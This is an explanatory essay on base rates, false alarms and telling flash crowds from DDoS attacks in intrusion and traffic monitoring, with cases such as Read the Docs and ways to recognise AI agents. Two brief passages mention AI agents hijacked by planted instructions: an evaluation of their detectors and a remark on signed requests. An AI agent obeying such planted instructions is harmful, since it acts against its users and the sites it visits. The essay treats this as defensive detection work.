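People judging a test tend to overlook the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked out how the base rate affects programs that search computer logs for intruders. He imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write a million audit records (log entries of what users and programs do) each day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000.

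Axelsson treats ten records as one event, which makes 100,000 events a day. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the site gets two true alarms and about one false one, a precision of 66%. If the detection rate drops to 70%, the precision only falls to 58%. With perfect detection but a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the site gets 100 false alarms a day and the precision falls to about 2%. When attacks are this rare, precision depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate.

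He assumed that a security officer would tolerate at most about one false alarm for each true one. No one had tested this in computer security, so he relied on studies of people running power stations, paper mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most operators would lose faith in the device well before half its alarms were false.

Few detectors of the time met his standard. Some had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, so only between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been true. More than twenty years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and a few reached 1 in 1,000. *GRASP* (2026) reports that its detector flagged between 0.23% and 12.85% of the processes in four test datasets. Those shares include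 any true alarms, but even the lowest is 230 times Axelsson's 1 in 100,000.

### A thousand series, checked every five minutes

The same arithmetic applies to traffic monitors because they test so often. An operator who checks 1,000 series, such as pages, servers or customers, every five minutes makes 288,000 tests a day. Even a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 produces about 29 false alarms a day, or 864 in a 30-day month. If one real runaway occurs each month and the monitor always catches it, one alarm in 865 is true.

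For an alarm to have an even chance of being true, the operator can allow only one false alarm a month, a rate of about 1 in 8.6 million. On a bell curve, this raises the threshold only from 3.7 standard deviations above the forecast to 5.2. Under the heavier tail that the library's staff fitted to their one-minute counts, the threshold would rise from 1,436 requests a minute to about 3,900. The Tuesday surge would then have set off the alarm some 16 minutes after it began, when traffic had already grown more than sixfold. The staff would also be extrapolating from 10,000 past counts to an event that should occur once in 8.6 million.

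### Sixty surges a year

The operator can avoid most of this problem by testing only surges, whatever their cause, instead of testing every five-minute count for an attack. Suppose the library has 60 surges a year, of which three are attacks and 57 are crowds. The base rate of attacks among surges is then 5%, far higher than among five-minute counts.

A test that flags 90% of attacks and 10% of crowds will flag 2.7 attacks and 5.7 crowds in an average year, so its precision is 32%. A flagged surge is still probably a crowd, but the odds that it is an attack have risen from 1:19 to 9:19. If a second test with the same rates makes its mistakes independently of the first, it multiplies the odds by nine again, to 81:19, and precision rises to 81%. But if the library acts only when both tests flag a surge, it catches 81% of attacks instead of 90%.

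These figures are rough because three attacks are too few to estimate the base rate precisely. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 1% to 14% for the base rate, so the first test's precision could be anywhere from 9% to 59%.

Looking only at surges also means missing attacks that cause none, such as the lockouts with wrong PINs.

### Two tests with the same blind spot

The jump from 32% to 81% requires independence of a particular kind. Both tests flag attacks more than crowds, so their results will always be related over all surges. What matters is whether the crowds that fool the first test are also more likely to fool the second, and whether the attacks that escape one escape the other. Here is what happens to the 60 surges as that correlation increases, if it is equally strong among attacks and among crowds:

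| Correlation | Attacks that both tests flag, of 3 | Crowds that both tests flag, of 57 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 69% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 45% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.7 | 32% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two tests, which would be hard to notice in a year's data, lowers the share of true alarms by 12 percentage points, because it nearly doubles the number of crowds that both tests wrongly flag. With a correlation of 1, the second test adds no information.

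Some correlation is likely, because one circumstance often affects several measurements at once. A school class sharing a single internet address sends many requests from that address and also asks for the same few pages, so a test of either might flag it. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), which analyses systems that match people against many attributes of a suspect, notes that large gatherings and seasonal shifts can make the matches depend on one another and so raise false alerts. The library should look for a second test that fails for different reasons. If the first test looks at what is requested, for example, the second could look at who is requesting it. The staff can check whether a second test is suitable by running it on the crowds that the first test wrongly flagged. The proportion it flags there is the one that matters, and the 10% measured over all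 crowds may be far too low.

### Records, alerts and incidents

One objection to Axelsson's figures is that they depend on the unit he counted. If his detector had judged each record separately, it would have flagged all 20 records from the two intrusions and ten harmless ones, and its precision would still be 67%. But the security officer would have to find the two intrusions among up to twelve separate leads, so precision by lead could be as low as 17%. Axelsson admitted that by fixing the unit at ten records he had "somewhat skirted the issue".

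Erbacher shows how much the choice of unit can affect the number of false alarms. He considers a network that received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011, about 120 million packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets would raise 442,698 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can look at 12 an hour, the network needs about 37,000 analysts on each shift and 147,000 in all. Analysts don't investigate packets one at a time, and Erbacher concedes that the problem is smaller for sessions, which group the many packets of one exchange. Even if every hundred flagged packets came from the same session, the network would need almost 1,500 analysts in all.

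Counting alerts can give a very different result from counting attacks. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts that a US supercomputing centre recorded between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, though from 2020 an automatic system dealt with some of them. About 0.01% of the alerts, more than 11,000, related to successful attacks. There were only 11 such attacks, and the network alerts could not detect four of them. In one attack, in November 2021, the intruder set off about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them for repeated attempts to log in to other machines.

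Counting every alert can inflate precision, because a single attack may produce thousands of true alerts. Merging repeated alerts into one incident corrects this and saves work. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that detection rules which don't limit repeated alerts cause significantly more work for analysts. False alarms also repeat, so the operator has to merge both true and false alerts before comparing their numbers. Bayes' theorem then applies to incidents as it does to records, with a different base rate and false alarm rate.

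### Sites where attacks are common

Axelsson thought that intrusions would have to make up 30% or more of log records to change his conclusion, by which point the site would have "a serious problem on its hands". But attacks could plausibly make up 30% of surges at a ticket company or a betting site. If half of the 60 surges were attacks, the first test alone would have a precision of 90%.

The test would then be less reliable for the surges it does not flag. With three attacks among 60 surges, an unflagged surge has a 0.6% chance of being an attack, so the operator can safely treat it as a crowd. With 30 attacks, the chance is 10%. The operator of a heavily attacked site therefore has more reason to believe an alarm, but less reason to assume that an unflagged surge is harmless.

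How common attacks are also depends on what the operator counts as one. At the supercomputing centre, at least 27% of alerts came from attempts that failed. More than a quarter of the team's alerts are therefore true if it wants to know about attempts, but only about one in 10,000 is true if it wants to know only about break-ins. Another 49% were "benign triggers", alerts that correctly matched a rule but were caused by legitimate business activity. Teams often respond to these by adding exceptions to the rule, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that such exceptions accumulate and persist. Each exception removes false alarms but also creates a gap that attackers can use to avoid detection.

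Test datasets often have attack rates that few live systems would see. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that follow instructions planted by an attacker. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. In their own test, with about as many attacked sessions as harmless ones, one detector's detection and false-alarm rates imply a precision of about 80%, meaning that about 80% of its alerts were true. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one.

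They also found that the false alarm rate depends on the kind of harmless traffic as well as on the detector. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% when the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they resembled attacks. A false alarm rate that the library measured in quiet weeks will therefore be too low for a week with a popular talk.

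### Cheap checks and waiting

Low precision matters less when an alarm costs little to check. Checking is worthwhile as long as

precision × damage avoided > cost of one check

Suppose a check takes five minutes, and catching a runaway early saves 20 hours of repair work, the time of 240 checks. The operator should then check any alarm with a better than 1 in 240 chance of being true. The monitor with 864 false alarms a month isn't worth using, since checking them would take 72 hours to save 20. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it would raise about 86 false alarms a month, which take just over seven hours to check. It would then save more time than it uses, though only about one alarm in 87 would be true. Lee, Fan and colleagues based the design of detectors on the same kind of reasoning, weighing the damage from intrusions against the resources needed to run the detector and respond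 to its alarms.

The formula assumes that people check the 80th false alarm as carefully as the first, which they probably don't. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which participants judged whether simulated alarms were threats. When 32% of the alarms were real, participants who had trained on sets with 52% real alarms found more threats and made fewer false accusations than those who had trained on sets with 12%. Erbacher adds that researchers often claim analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance, but never test it. Automatic checks, such as the one Google News used in 2009, avoid analyst fatigue.

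An operator who cannot easily check a signal can sometimes wait before acting. Acting on every signal wastes effort when attacks are rare, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long to wait. The best policy was hard to put into practice, so the paper also derives a simpler one that considers only the near future. In simulations, the simpler policy behaved much like the best one and outperformed common rules such as "m-strike" policies, which act after a set number of signals. *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) considers the waiting time together with the detector's settings, which makes sense because a looser threshold produces more signals worth waiting on.

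Waiting for a second reading helps. After one flag from the library's first test, the chance of an attack is 32%. If an independent second reading also flags the surge, the chance rises to 81%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to 5%. Successive readings from the same monitor are rarely independent, so waiting another minute usually gives the staff less information than this. The surge may also grow in the meantime, as the library's did, doubling every six minutes. Whether delay is acceptable depends on the damage an attack does in that time and the harm from acting wrongly. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) finds that even with perfect detectors, responding in the middle stages of an intrusion is sometimes worse in the long run than resetting the system occasionally.

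### An alarm budget

A team can start with the number of false alarms it has time to investigate and work back to the false alarm rate. If the operator of the 1,000 series can look at three false alarms a day, the rate has to be about 1 in 96,000. The team then compares detectors by what they catch at that rate.

Limiting false alarms can change how detectors rank. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compared several methods on simulated computer logs with planted attacks. Signatures, which are fixed patterns of known attacks, found 73% of the cases but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, signatures found nothing, behaviour baselines found 7%, and a method that combines evidence from several detectors and gives rare signals more weight found 49%.

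Controlling precision directly is harder. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, start from rules that give the detector an allowance for false alarms. Each test uses up some of the allowance, and each alarm restores some. In the simplest version, the false alarm rates of all the tests so far must add up to no more than the number of alarms multiplied by the share of them that may be false. If the operator tolerates 10% and the monitor raises one alarm in a month of 8.64 million tests, the tests' false alarm rates can average at most 1 in 86 million. In a long quiet stretch, the allowance shrinks towards zero and the detector stops raising alarms.

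Rebjock and colleagues prevent this by gradually giving old tests and alarms less weight in the calculation, which keeps the allowance above a minimum. Their guarantee applies to the average share of alarms that are false, with periods without alarms counted as zero. At a site with hardly any real attacks, that average can stay low even if almost every alarm is false. The guarantee also requires a forecast that accurately estimates the probability of extreme values.

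### Ranking

Ranking sorts alarms by how likely they are to be true, or by the damage at stake, so that a team with time to check only five checks the top five. The score has to suit the problem. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) tested scores that favour rare or irregular alerts. In one dataset, 31% of alerts were for the same web-server error, and all of these came from an attack, but the scores ranked harmless alerts above them. A flood also produces many identical events, so a traffic monitor that ranked by rarity alone would put it near the bottom.

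Roelofs et al. (2024) combined many weak signals at a company with more than 50,000 employees, and their model found all 592 known attacks with only two false positives. Whether an operator can expect similar results depends partly on how the company learned of those 592 attacks, because the test could not include attacks that nobody had found.

### Staged tests

Staging runs a quick, loose test on everything and slower tests only on what the first one flags. For the 1,000 series, a threshold with a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 produces about 29 false alarms a day from 288,000 tests. A program then examines the requests behind each alarm and wrongly passes 1 in 100 of the false ones, which leaves about nine a month. A person spends half an hour on each of those and mistakes about one in ten for real, which leaves fewer than one a month. The three rates multiply to 1 in 10 million, slightly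 better than the 1 in 8.6 million that no single threshold could plausibly achieve.

If the second and third stages each catch 90% of real runaways, the monitor still detects 81% of them, and about 48% of the remaining alarms are true. As with the two tests on surges, this calculation assumes that the stages fail independently. The first stage should be loose because later stages can't recover a runaway that it discards.

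Microsoft uses a late stage of this kind, an AI detection agent that looks for further threats in incidents already under investigation. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1% of them true. The base rate is far higher in open incidents than in raw logs. The figure comes from the company's own evaluation and from the few customers who gave feedback, and it doesn't cover attacks that never became incidents. To estimate how many real cases the early stages throw away, an operator can also send a small random sample of the discarded cases to the final stage.

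## Examining who is sending the requests and what they ask for

A second test is most useful when it fails for different reasons than the count that raised the alarm, so it needs to use other evidence. Web servers already log some of it, typically the time of each request, the sender's internet address, the item requested, whether the server supplied it, and the user-agent. The operator can use these records to work out how many senders there are, which networks they use, how fast each one sends requests, and what they ask for.

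### Two crowds, two password hunts and a worm

Much of the later research builds on the comparison that Jung and colleagues published in 2002. They used logs of the crowds that visited the television play-along site in February 2000 and followed Chile's presidential election online in December 1999. For attacks, they used 2001 logs from seven other servers. Attackers had spent weeks guessing passwords on two of these, and the other five had received the malformed requests that spread the Code Red worm.

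The researchers also grouped the senders' addresses into networks, meaning blocks of neighbouring addresses that belong to one organisation or provider. The last column below gives the published share of networks that had sent requests before the surge.

| Log | Requests in the surge | Addresses | Networks | Addresses per network | Networks seen before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play-along crowd | 9,245,399 | 34,349 | 8,689 | 4.0 | 42.7% |
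| Chile crowd | 2,385,811 | 18,281 | 1,507 | 12.1 | 82.9% |
| Code Red, bit.nl | 35,657 | 11,092 | 6,155 | 1.8 | unknown |
| Code Red, spccctxus | 192 | 192 | 186 | 1.0 | 1.8% |
| Code Red, rellim | 143 | 143 | 67 | 2.1 | 14.3% |
| Code Red, creighton | 51 | 51 | 51 | 1.0 | 0.6% |
| Code Red, fullnote | 28 | 28 | 28 | 1.0 | 0% |

In both crowds, requests rose because more people came. The play-along site reached 6,719 requests a second, but each address averaged only about 2.7 requests a minute over the 100-minute event. The rate per address was lower during the crowds than outside them, probably because people who wait longer for one page request the next one later. In the password logs, each peak came from a single address, usually sending 600 to 1,000 requests a minute. Code Red's traffic, like a crowd's, grew because more machines joined in, but in the largest log each machine's request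 rate stayed the same however busy the server was.

One of the clearest differences was that 43% to 83% of the networks in the crowds had visited before, compared with 0% to 14.3% of those in the worm's traffic. Grouping addresses into networks is essential, because few individual addresses had visited before in any of the events.

The percentages for the worm seem to contain an error. The creighton log has 51 attacking networks, so even one familiar network would make up 2% of them, and the published 0.6% is impossible. The researchers may have divided by the number of networks that had sent ordinary requests, which would produce the published figures. Dividing by the attacking networks, as they did for the crowds, gives about 15% for spccctxus, 2% for creighton, 1.5% for rellim and still zero for fullnote. The range barely changes, so the worm still differs from the crowds.

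A more serious problem is that the crowds visited busy sites and the worm mostly visited tiny ones. The creighton server had received visitors from fewer than 200 other networks in eight days, so almost any group of new visitors would have looked unfamiliar. Readers who follow a link from a popular site to a small one will also come mostly from networks new to the small site. Jung and colleagues acknowledge a related bias. A server that favours familiar networks will tend to turn away people on small networks, which are less likely to have visited before.

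Clients were also distributed differently across networks. In a crowd, the distribution follows the population, so big providers each supply many visitors. One tenth of the networks sent 60% of the play-along requests and 90% of the Chilean ones. Infected machines were spread much more evenly, often with one per network.

The last difference was in what the senders requested. Requests in the crowds followed a Zipf-like distribution, in which the second most popular item gets roughly half as many requests as the most popular, the third a third as many, and so on. The worm requested the same address on every server, and nearly all the password guessing targeted two or three addresses. Jung and colleagues expected that other attacks might instead request a large set of files, including some that don't exist.

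These findings are based on two crowds and a few attacks from around 2000. Four of the five worm logs contain 414 attacking requests in total, and the fifth has no ordinary traffic to compare the attacks with. None of the attack logs records a deliberate flood, because the attackers were trying to get into the servers rather than overload them.

### Reducing the spread of senders to one number

An operator can't read a table of networks every minute, so it helps to have one number that shows how evenly traffic is spread. In *Mining Anomalies Using Traffic Feature Distributions* (2005), Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed entropy for this purpose. If network i sends a share pᵢ of the requests, then

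entropy = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one network sends everything, and log₂ n when n networks send equal amounts.

Suppose half of the library's 600 requests a minute come from the town's main broadband provider, a quarter from a mobile operator, and an eighth each from a college and the council. The entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3, or 1.75 bits. On the Tuesday of the surge, another 5,400 requests a minute arrive. The entropy then depends on where they come from:

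| Source of the extra 5,400 requests | Entropy |
|---|---|
| The usual four networks, in the usual proportions | 1.75 bits |
| One hosting company | 0.64 |
| 2,700 hijacked computers, each on a different network | 10.90 |
| Four networks never seen before, in the proportions 4:2:1:1 | 2.22 |

A local crowd doesn't change entropy, while an attack can raise or lower it. In the last row, entropy barely changes even though nine in ten requests come from unfamiliar networks, because the formula uses only the size of each share, not which network it belongs to. The operator therefore also needs to know what share of requests comes from familiar networks.

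Lakhina and colleagues applied the measure to whole backbone networks, using the addresses and ports at both ends of each connection. (A port is a number that tells a computer which program a connection is for.) At that scale, it can distinguish several kinds of trouble. A flood concentrates traffic on one destination address, while a scan for weak points on one machine spreads it over many destination ports. On a single web server, crowds and floods both go to the same address and port, so only the senders and the requested pages can be compared. The entropy of the pages falls when a radio audience rushes to the flood photographs, but it also falls when a worm requests the same file from every server.

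### A real flood beside a football crowd

Jung and colleagues had no log of a flood attack. *Parametric Differences Between a Real-world Distributed Denial-of-Service Attack and a Flash Event* (Bhatia, Mohay and colleagues, 2011) compares ten minutes of traffic from a 2007 distributed denial-of-service attack with two hours of traffic to the 1998 World Cup site during a semi-final.

The attack came from 8,585 addresses, which sent an average of 8,675 packets each. The football crowd came from 41,566 addresses, which sent an average of 378 requests each. Per minute, an attacking address sent about 275 times as many packets as a football address sent requests. The difference in traffic was smaller than that, because the attack consisted of tiny "ping" packets and one web request takes several packets to deliver.

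Comparing how evenly the traffic is spread across addresses is fairer, since the result doesn't depend on the unit. Bhatia and colleagues measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. It was 0.89 for the attack, whose machines all sent roughly similar amounts of traffic, and 2.53 for the crowd, in which a few addresses sent most of the requests. (They say that 90% of the crowd's addresses sent less than 10% of its requests, but with a coefficient of 2.53 the busiest tenth can't have sent more than about 86%.) They suspect the busiest addresses were proxies, which pass on the requests of many people, or crawlers, programs that read a site page by page.

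The timing of new addresses also differed. The attackers switched their machines on together, so unfamiliar addresses appeared in a rush and then almost stopped. In the crowd, new addresses kept appearing as more people heard about the match or sat down to follow it. Bhatia and colleagues attributed this difference to the size of botnets, which at the time usually had a few thousand machines active at once. They acknowledge that their two recordings are very different, and they expected attackers to start imitating the irregular timing of human visitors soon.

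### Attacks that resemble crowds

When attackers send ordinary-looking requests slowly from many machines, the operator has to look for signs of a person behind each request. The defence in Kandula and colleagues' *Botz-4-Sale* does this by giving visitors to an overloaded server a puzzle, such as distorted letters to copy, and watching how they react. People who can't or won't solve it reload the page a few times and give up, while attacking machines keep sending requests. The system blocks the addresses that persist, then turns the puzzle off so that people who didn't solve it can get in too.

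Puzzles that check whether a visitor is human irritate people, and programs can solve some of them. In *Modeling Human Behavior for Defense against Flash-Crowd Attacks* (2009), Oikonomou and Mirkovic add that the person who solves a puzzle at the start of a session may not be the one who sends the rest of the requests. They propose three tests that run without the visitor noticing.

One test models the timing of a visitor's clicks. It divides them into sessions separated by pauses of various lengths, and records how many clicks each session contains and how quickly they come. When trained on a site's own past logs, it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of people in most trials. It did worse when trained on a quiet site and applied to a busier one, especially when trained on a small charity's logs and tested on the World Cup's. A model trained on a site's quiet weeks has much the same problem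 during a flash event.

Another test scores the path a visitor takes through the site:

score = (1 + sum of the probabilities of the links followed) / number of pages

Suppose 60% of the library's readers go from the home page to the search form, and half of those go on to a book's record. That path scores (1 + 0.6 + 0.5)/3, or 0.7. Programs that pick links at random score lower because they mostly land on links people ignore, such as the copyright notice. With a cut-off of 0.05, Oikonomou and Mirkovic wrongly flagged nobody, missed about 2% of simulated bots, and caught 92% before the 24th request.

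Under this formula, a path of n pages can't score less than 1/n, so the test can't flag anyone before the 21st request. The formula also gives a probability of zero to any link that didn't appear in the training data. The flood photographs went online this week, so a listener keen on local history who clicks through 25 of them in a row would score at most a little over 0.04, and the library would treat them as a bot. Jung and colleagues found that many of the files requested in a crowd hadn't been requested before it arrived, so these mistakes are likely to be common.

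The remaining test plants links that software can find but people can't see, and flags any visitor that follows one. If half the links on a page are hidden, a program choosing at random hits one after two requests on average. Oikonomou and Mirkovic calculated this estimate and had not yet tried the test on people. The test also flags well-meaning crawlers that follow every link.

They aimed to force attackers to use more machines than most could get, and did not claim to stop every attack. They estimated that 99% of botnets at the time had fewer than 20,000 machines, and calculated that the timing test would raise the number needed for a ten-minute attack on a typical server to at least 25,000. That margin was comfortable in 2009, but more recent attacks have used over a million addresses.

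### Entangled flows

Most web traffic is now encrypted, so a network operator without the site's keys can't see which pages visitors request. The operator can still see flows, which are records of single connections with their start time, duration, and number of packets and bytes. *Tanchun* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared flows from five real web attacks with ordinary web traffic from the Japanese archive that Siffer and colleagues used. In a plot that placed similar flows close together, the attack and ordinary flows were thoroughly mixed, even though they came from different networks and could have differed for that reason alone.

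Grouping all the flows between one client and one server gave a better separation, but this evidence is weaker because some of the separation may come from differences between the networks. The measurements also changed over time and across attacks. Features of ordinary traffic, such as flow and byte counts, changed by 34% on average within a week, and they changed by 227% between one type of attack and another.

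Their detector, also called Tanchun, therefore learns from coarser descriptions. It follows each client for 15 seconds and, during training, rates it as high, medium or low on seven qualities, including how intensely, continuously and regularly it sends, and how alike its connections are. It measures regularity as 1/(1 + coefficient of variation). A program that opens two connections every second scores 1, or high. A reader who opens six connections in one second and one in each of two others scores about 0.53, or medium.

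Li and colleagues report Tanchun's F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate and have a maximum of 1. Tanchun averaged 0.988 overall. It scored 0.999 on a simulated flood in which each machine sent only two requests a second, and 0.955 on types of attack that were not in its training data. In a trial that mixed recorded attacks into a campus web server's real traffic, most scores for unfamiliar attacks were about 0.9 or higher.

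These scores have the usual base-rate problem. The harmless traffic was also everyday use, which is easier to tell from an attack than a flash event is. Regularity can also mislead, because plenty of legitimate software behaves regularly. A program that checks the library's catalogue every second for newly returned books would look as persistent, steady and uniform as a bot in a flood.

### Read the Docs, June 2026

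Read the Docs hosts documentation for software projects. Fischer (2026), in *Understanding the Recent DDoS Attack Against Read the Docs*, describes an attack that lasted nearly ten days and peaked at more than 5.5 million requests a minute, compared with a normal daily peak of under 100,000. The requests came from millions of addresses on hundreds of networks, including home connections and hosting companies. The attackers varied the technical details that filters use to recognise particular software, and when the site's staff blocked one pattern, the attackers switched to another.

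On each feature that Jung and colleagues proposed, this attack looks different from the attacks of 2001.

Requests per sender would probably not have distinguished this attack from a crowd. If a million addresses were active in the peak minute, each sent five or six requests on average, not far above the World Cup crowd's three. Figures from another attack suggest that such low rates are now normal. The security vendor DataDome reports that a content platform it protects received more than 2.4 billion requests in five hours from over 1.2 million addresses, or about 2,000 each, which is fewer than seven a minute.

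Jung and colleagues also expected the request rate per visitor in a crowd to fall as the server slows. This would have been hard to see at Read the Docs, because Cloudflare, which stores and delivers copies of websites' pages, kept serving the documentation even while the site's own servers struggled. The attackers responded to the site's limits rather than its speed, raising their request rate until a block took effect and then backing off. A crowd has no reason to do that, so the oscillation was a sign of an attack, though it took time to appear.

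Checking for familiar networks would also have helped less than in 2001, because Read the Docs has hundreds of thousands of readers around the world and has probably received traffic from most large home internet providers before. Comparing smaller blocks of addresses might still have revealed unfamiliar ones. The arrival of new addresses, which Bhatia and colleagues added to the list in 2011, would have been misleading, because the attackers kept moving to broader sets of addresses and so resembled a growing crowd.

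Earlier attacks on the site came from a few countries, address blocks or browser signatures, but Fischer says this one came from every country at once. A rule that flags concentrated traffic would miss such an attack. Cloudflare also applied the site's limits separately in each of its data centres, so each centre counted only a fraction of the requests. Comparing the traffic with the site's usual audience could have worked better, because people presumably read documentation during working hours and wouldn't arrive from every time zone at once.

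The senders' requests still identified them as attackers. They concentrated on pages that didn't exist and on temporary redirects, because Cloudflare had no stored copies of these and had to pass each request to the site's own servers. In a Hacker News thread, *Understanding the recent DDoS attack against Read the Docs*, Fischer (posting as davidfischer) said that almost all of the attack's requests were of this kind and practically none were for real documentation. When the attackers found a pattern that worked, they sent millions of variations on it.

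Crowds sometimes request missing pages, as when a newspaper misprints a link, but then everybody requests the same one. The entropy of a million requests for missing pages is zero if they are all for the same address, and about 20 bits if each is for a different one. An operator who tracked this entropy would probably have recognised this attack within minutes.

The attackers had a practical reason to request such odd things, because Cloudflare would have answered most requests for popular pages from its stored copies. Sites that mostly serve fixed pages have some of this protection, since an attacker who imitates readers closely adds little load to their servers. The library's catalogue lacks it because every search makes the server do fresh work, and a made-up search for "flood 1953" looks the same as a reader's.

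Recognising an attack is easier than picking out the attackers. Oikonomou and Mirkovic had already criticised the 2002 features as helpful for detecting an attack but too imprecise to identify the machines taking part. Fischer likewise could see that the surge was hostile, but any limit strict enough to stop a sender making a handful of requests would also have restricted legitimate bots. He also rejected testing every visitor's browser, because that would have broken every program that fetches documentation automatically.

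### Crowds made of machines

Fischer assumed that a documentation site has legitimate automated visitors. Many other sites now have more automated visitors than human ones. In *What just happened to TheNumbers.com should worry us all*, Follows (2026) interviewed Bruce Nash, who runs The-Numbers.com, a database of film takings that journalists and researchers use. Nash estimates that people make up only 10% of his traffic. The number of crawlers collecting text to train AI models rose from 2024. There was another jump around December 2025, which he attributes to AI agents and to people using AI to write scrapers (programs that copy a site's pages in bulk).

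On 5 March 2026 the site's servers went down. Nash's team first blamed the volume of AI traffic, and Hackaday, summarising the interview, gave that as the cause. But the logs also showed visitors looking for back doors. Prediction markets such as Polymarket use the site's figures to settle bets on opening weekends, so anyone who saw the numbers early could profit. Follows finds an intruder plausible and says the cause remains an open question. The team never switched the old server back on, so nobody learned whether it could have survived the load alone. Nash expected it to go down again if they did, possibly within minutes, which fits either explanation.

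Overload by scrapers doesn't fit neatly under any of the three causes of a surge. It can do as much harm as an attack, and Follows quotes the editor of LWN, a Linux news site, who called crawler traffic from millions of addresses a distributed denial-of-service attack. But a company that copies a site wants the site to keep working, so it lacks an attacker's intent. The traffic isn't runaway activity either, unless failed requests trigger more requests.

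The 2002 features tend to misclassify such traffic. Follows cites a finding by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, that bots make about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive requests, because they read obscure pages that people rarely open. A scraper that reads everything once spreads its requests evenly across pages, unlike a crowd. Fischer and his colleagues see badly configured scrapers every week. He told them apart from the June attack by checking whether the visitors collected anything useful.

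A crowd's requests can also come through machines. Suppose the radio audience asks AI assistants about the flood photographs instead of opening the library's page. The assistants send the same 5,400 extra requests a minute from 30 addresses in three companies' data centres. Each address sends 180 requests a minute, the requests come at regular intervals, and none of the networks has sent the library requests before. Nearly every test so far would point to an attack, although 900 people a minute want to see the photographs. David Bray's reasoning about cloud addresses at the FCC would fail here for the same reason.

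Knowing whether a visitor is a human or a bot is therefore no longer enough to tell whether the visit is legitimate. A shopping agent may be buying a coat for its user, while ticket bots buy seats to resell and hacktivists flood a site by hand. Nash now counts six audiences: people, search engines, AI training crawlers, AI tools that fetch pages to answer a question, agents, and prediction-market traders. He added instructions to the site for AI systems on how to license the data, and says that licensing enquiries have risen roughly tenfold, so some of the bots he might have blocked were evidently working for future customers.

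Whether traffic is legitimate depends partly on what the site's owner permits. Read the Docs tolerates crawlers that keep to a reasonable rate, but The Cutting Room Floor, a wiki about video games, doesn't want AI agents at all. Xkeeper (2026) explains in *August 27 TCRF DDoS Attack Postmortem* that anyone who visits the wiki with the user-agent "Claude-code", the name of Anthropic's coding agent, goes on a ban list and gets an error page on later visits, even without the agent. Before judging a surge of automated visits, an operator needs a written rule about which automated visitors may come, how fast, and for what purpose.

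### Recognising agents, declared or not

To apply such a rule, the operator has to know which visitors are agents. *FP-Agent (2026)* tested whether a site can recognise AI agents that control a web browser. Behaviour identified them much better than the browser's technical fingerprint, such as its version and settings, which worked poorly, particularly when several agents used the same browser. The agents differed from people, and from one another, in how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Some pasted whole phrases where a person would type them letter by letter, and some made the pointer jump to a button without crossing the space between.

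Akamai reports similar results from its own research. Agents moved the mouse directly from one point to the next, often with gaps of two to three seconds between actions. The people its model mistook for agents were mostly visitors who opened a page, clicked one link and left. Akamai calls these genuine edge cases, but they would be much more common in a flash event, when many people come for a single page. The false alarm rate would then rise just when the operator most needs the test. Mouse movements also can't help with requests that never load a page, such as those from the library's phone app or most of the flood at Read the Docs.

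Agents can also identify themselves, most simply by giving a name in the user-agent. A sender can write any name there, so sites check whether the request's address belongs to the company named. Akamai says most well-behaved bots come from predictable addresses or networks, though keeping track of them takes guesswork and a lot of maintenance. Declaring a name also carries a risk for the agent's user, as visitors to The Cutting Room Floor found, so some users will prefer to hide it.

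A digital signature is harder to fake. The agent's operator signs each request with a secret key and publishes a matching key, which any site can use to check the signature. Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* describes the company's work with OpenAI and other AI companies to make one such scheme, Web Bot Auth, practical. Visa and Mastercard have schemes with similar aims for agents that shop. Akamai sells bot management and so gains if sites adopt these schemes, but sites would benefit too. If the library could verify that 4,000 of its extra requests came from one assistant, it could give that assistant its own baseline and limit, and ask its operator about the increase. Attackers could no longer get past a filter by claiming to be the assistant.

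A valid signature shows who holds the key, but not what the request is for. One key may cover millions of users, some of them scalpers. An agent can also follow instructions that an attacker planted, and its requests would still carry a valid signature. A missing signature is weak evidence too, since ordinary browsers and many small, harmless programs don't sign their requests. Akamai concludes that sorting bots into verified and unverified is no longer enough, and that bot-management products must detect intent. These products have to infer intent from behaviour, because it doesn't appear in the request, and they will sometimes be wrong.

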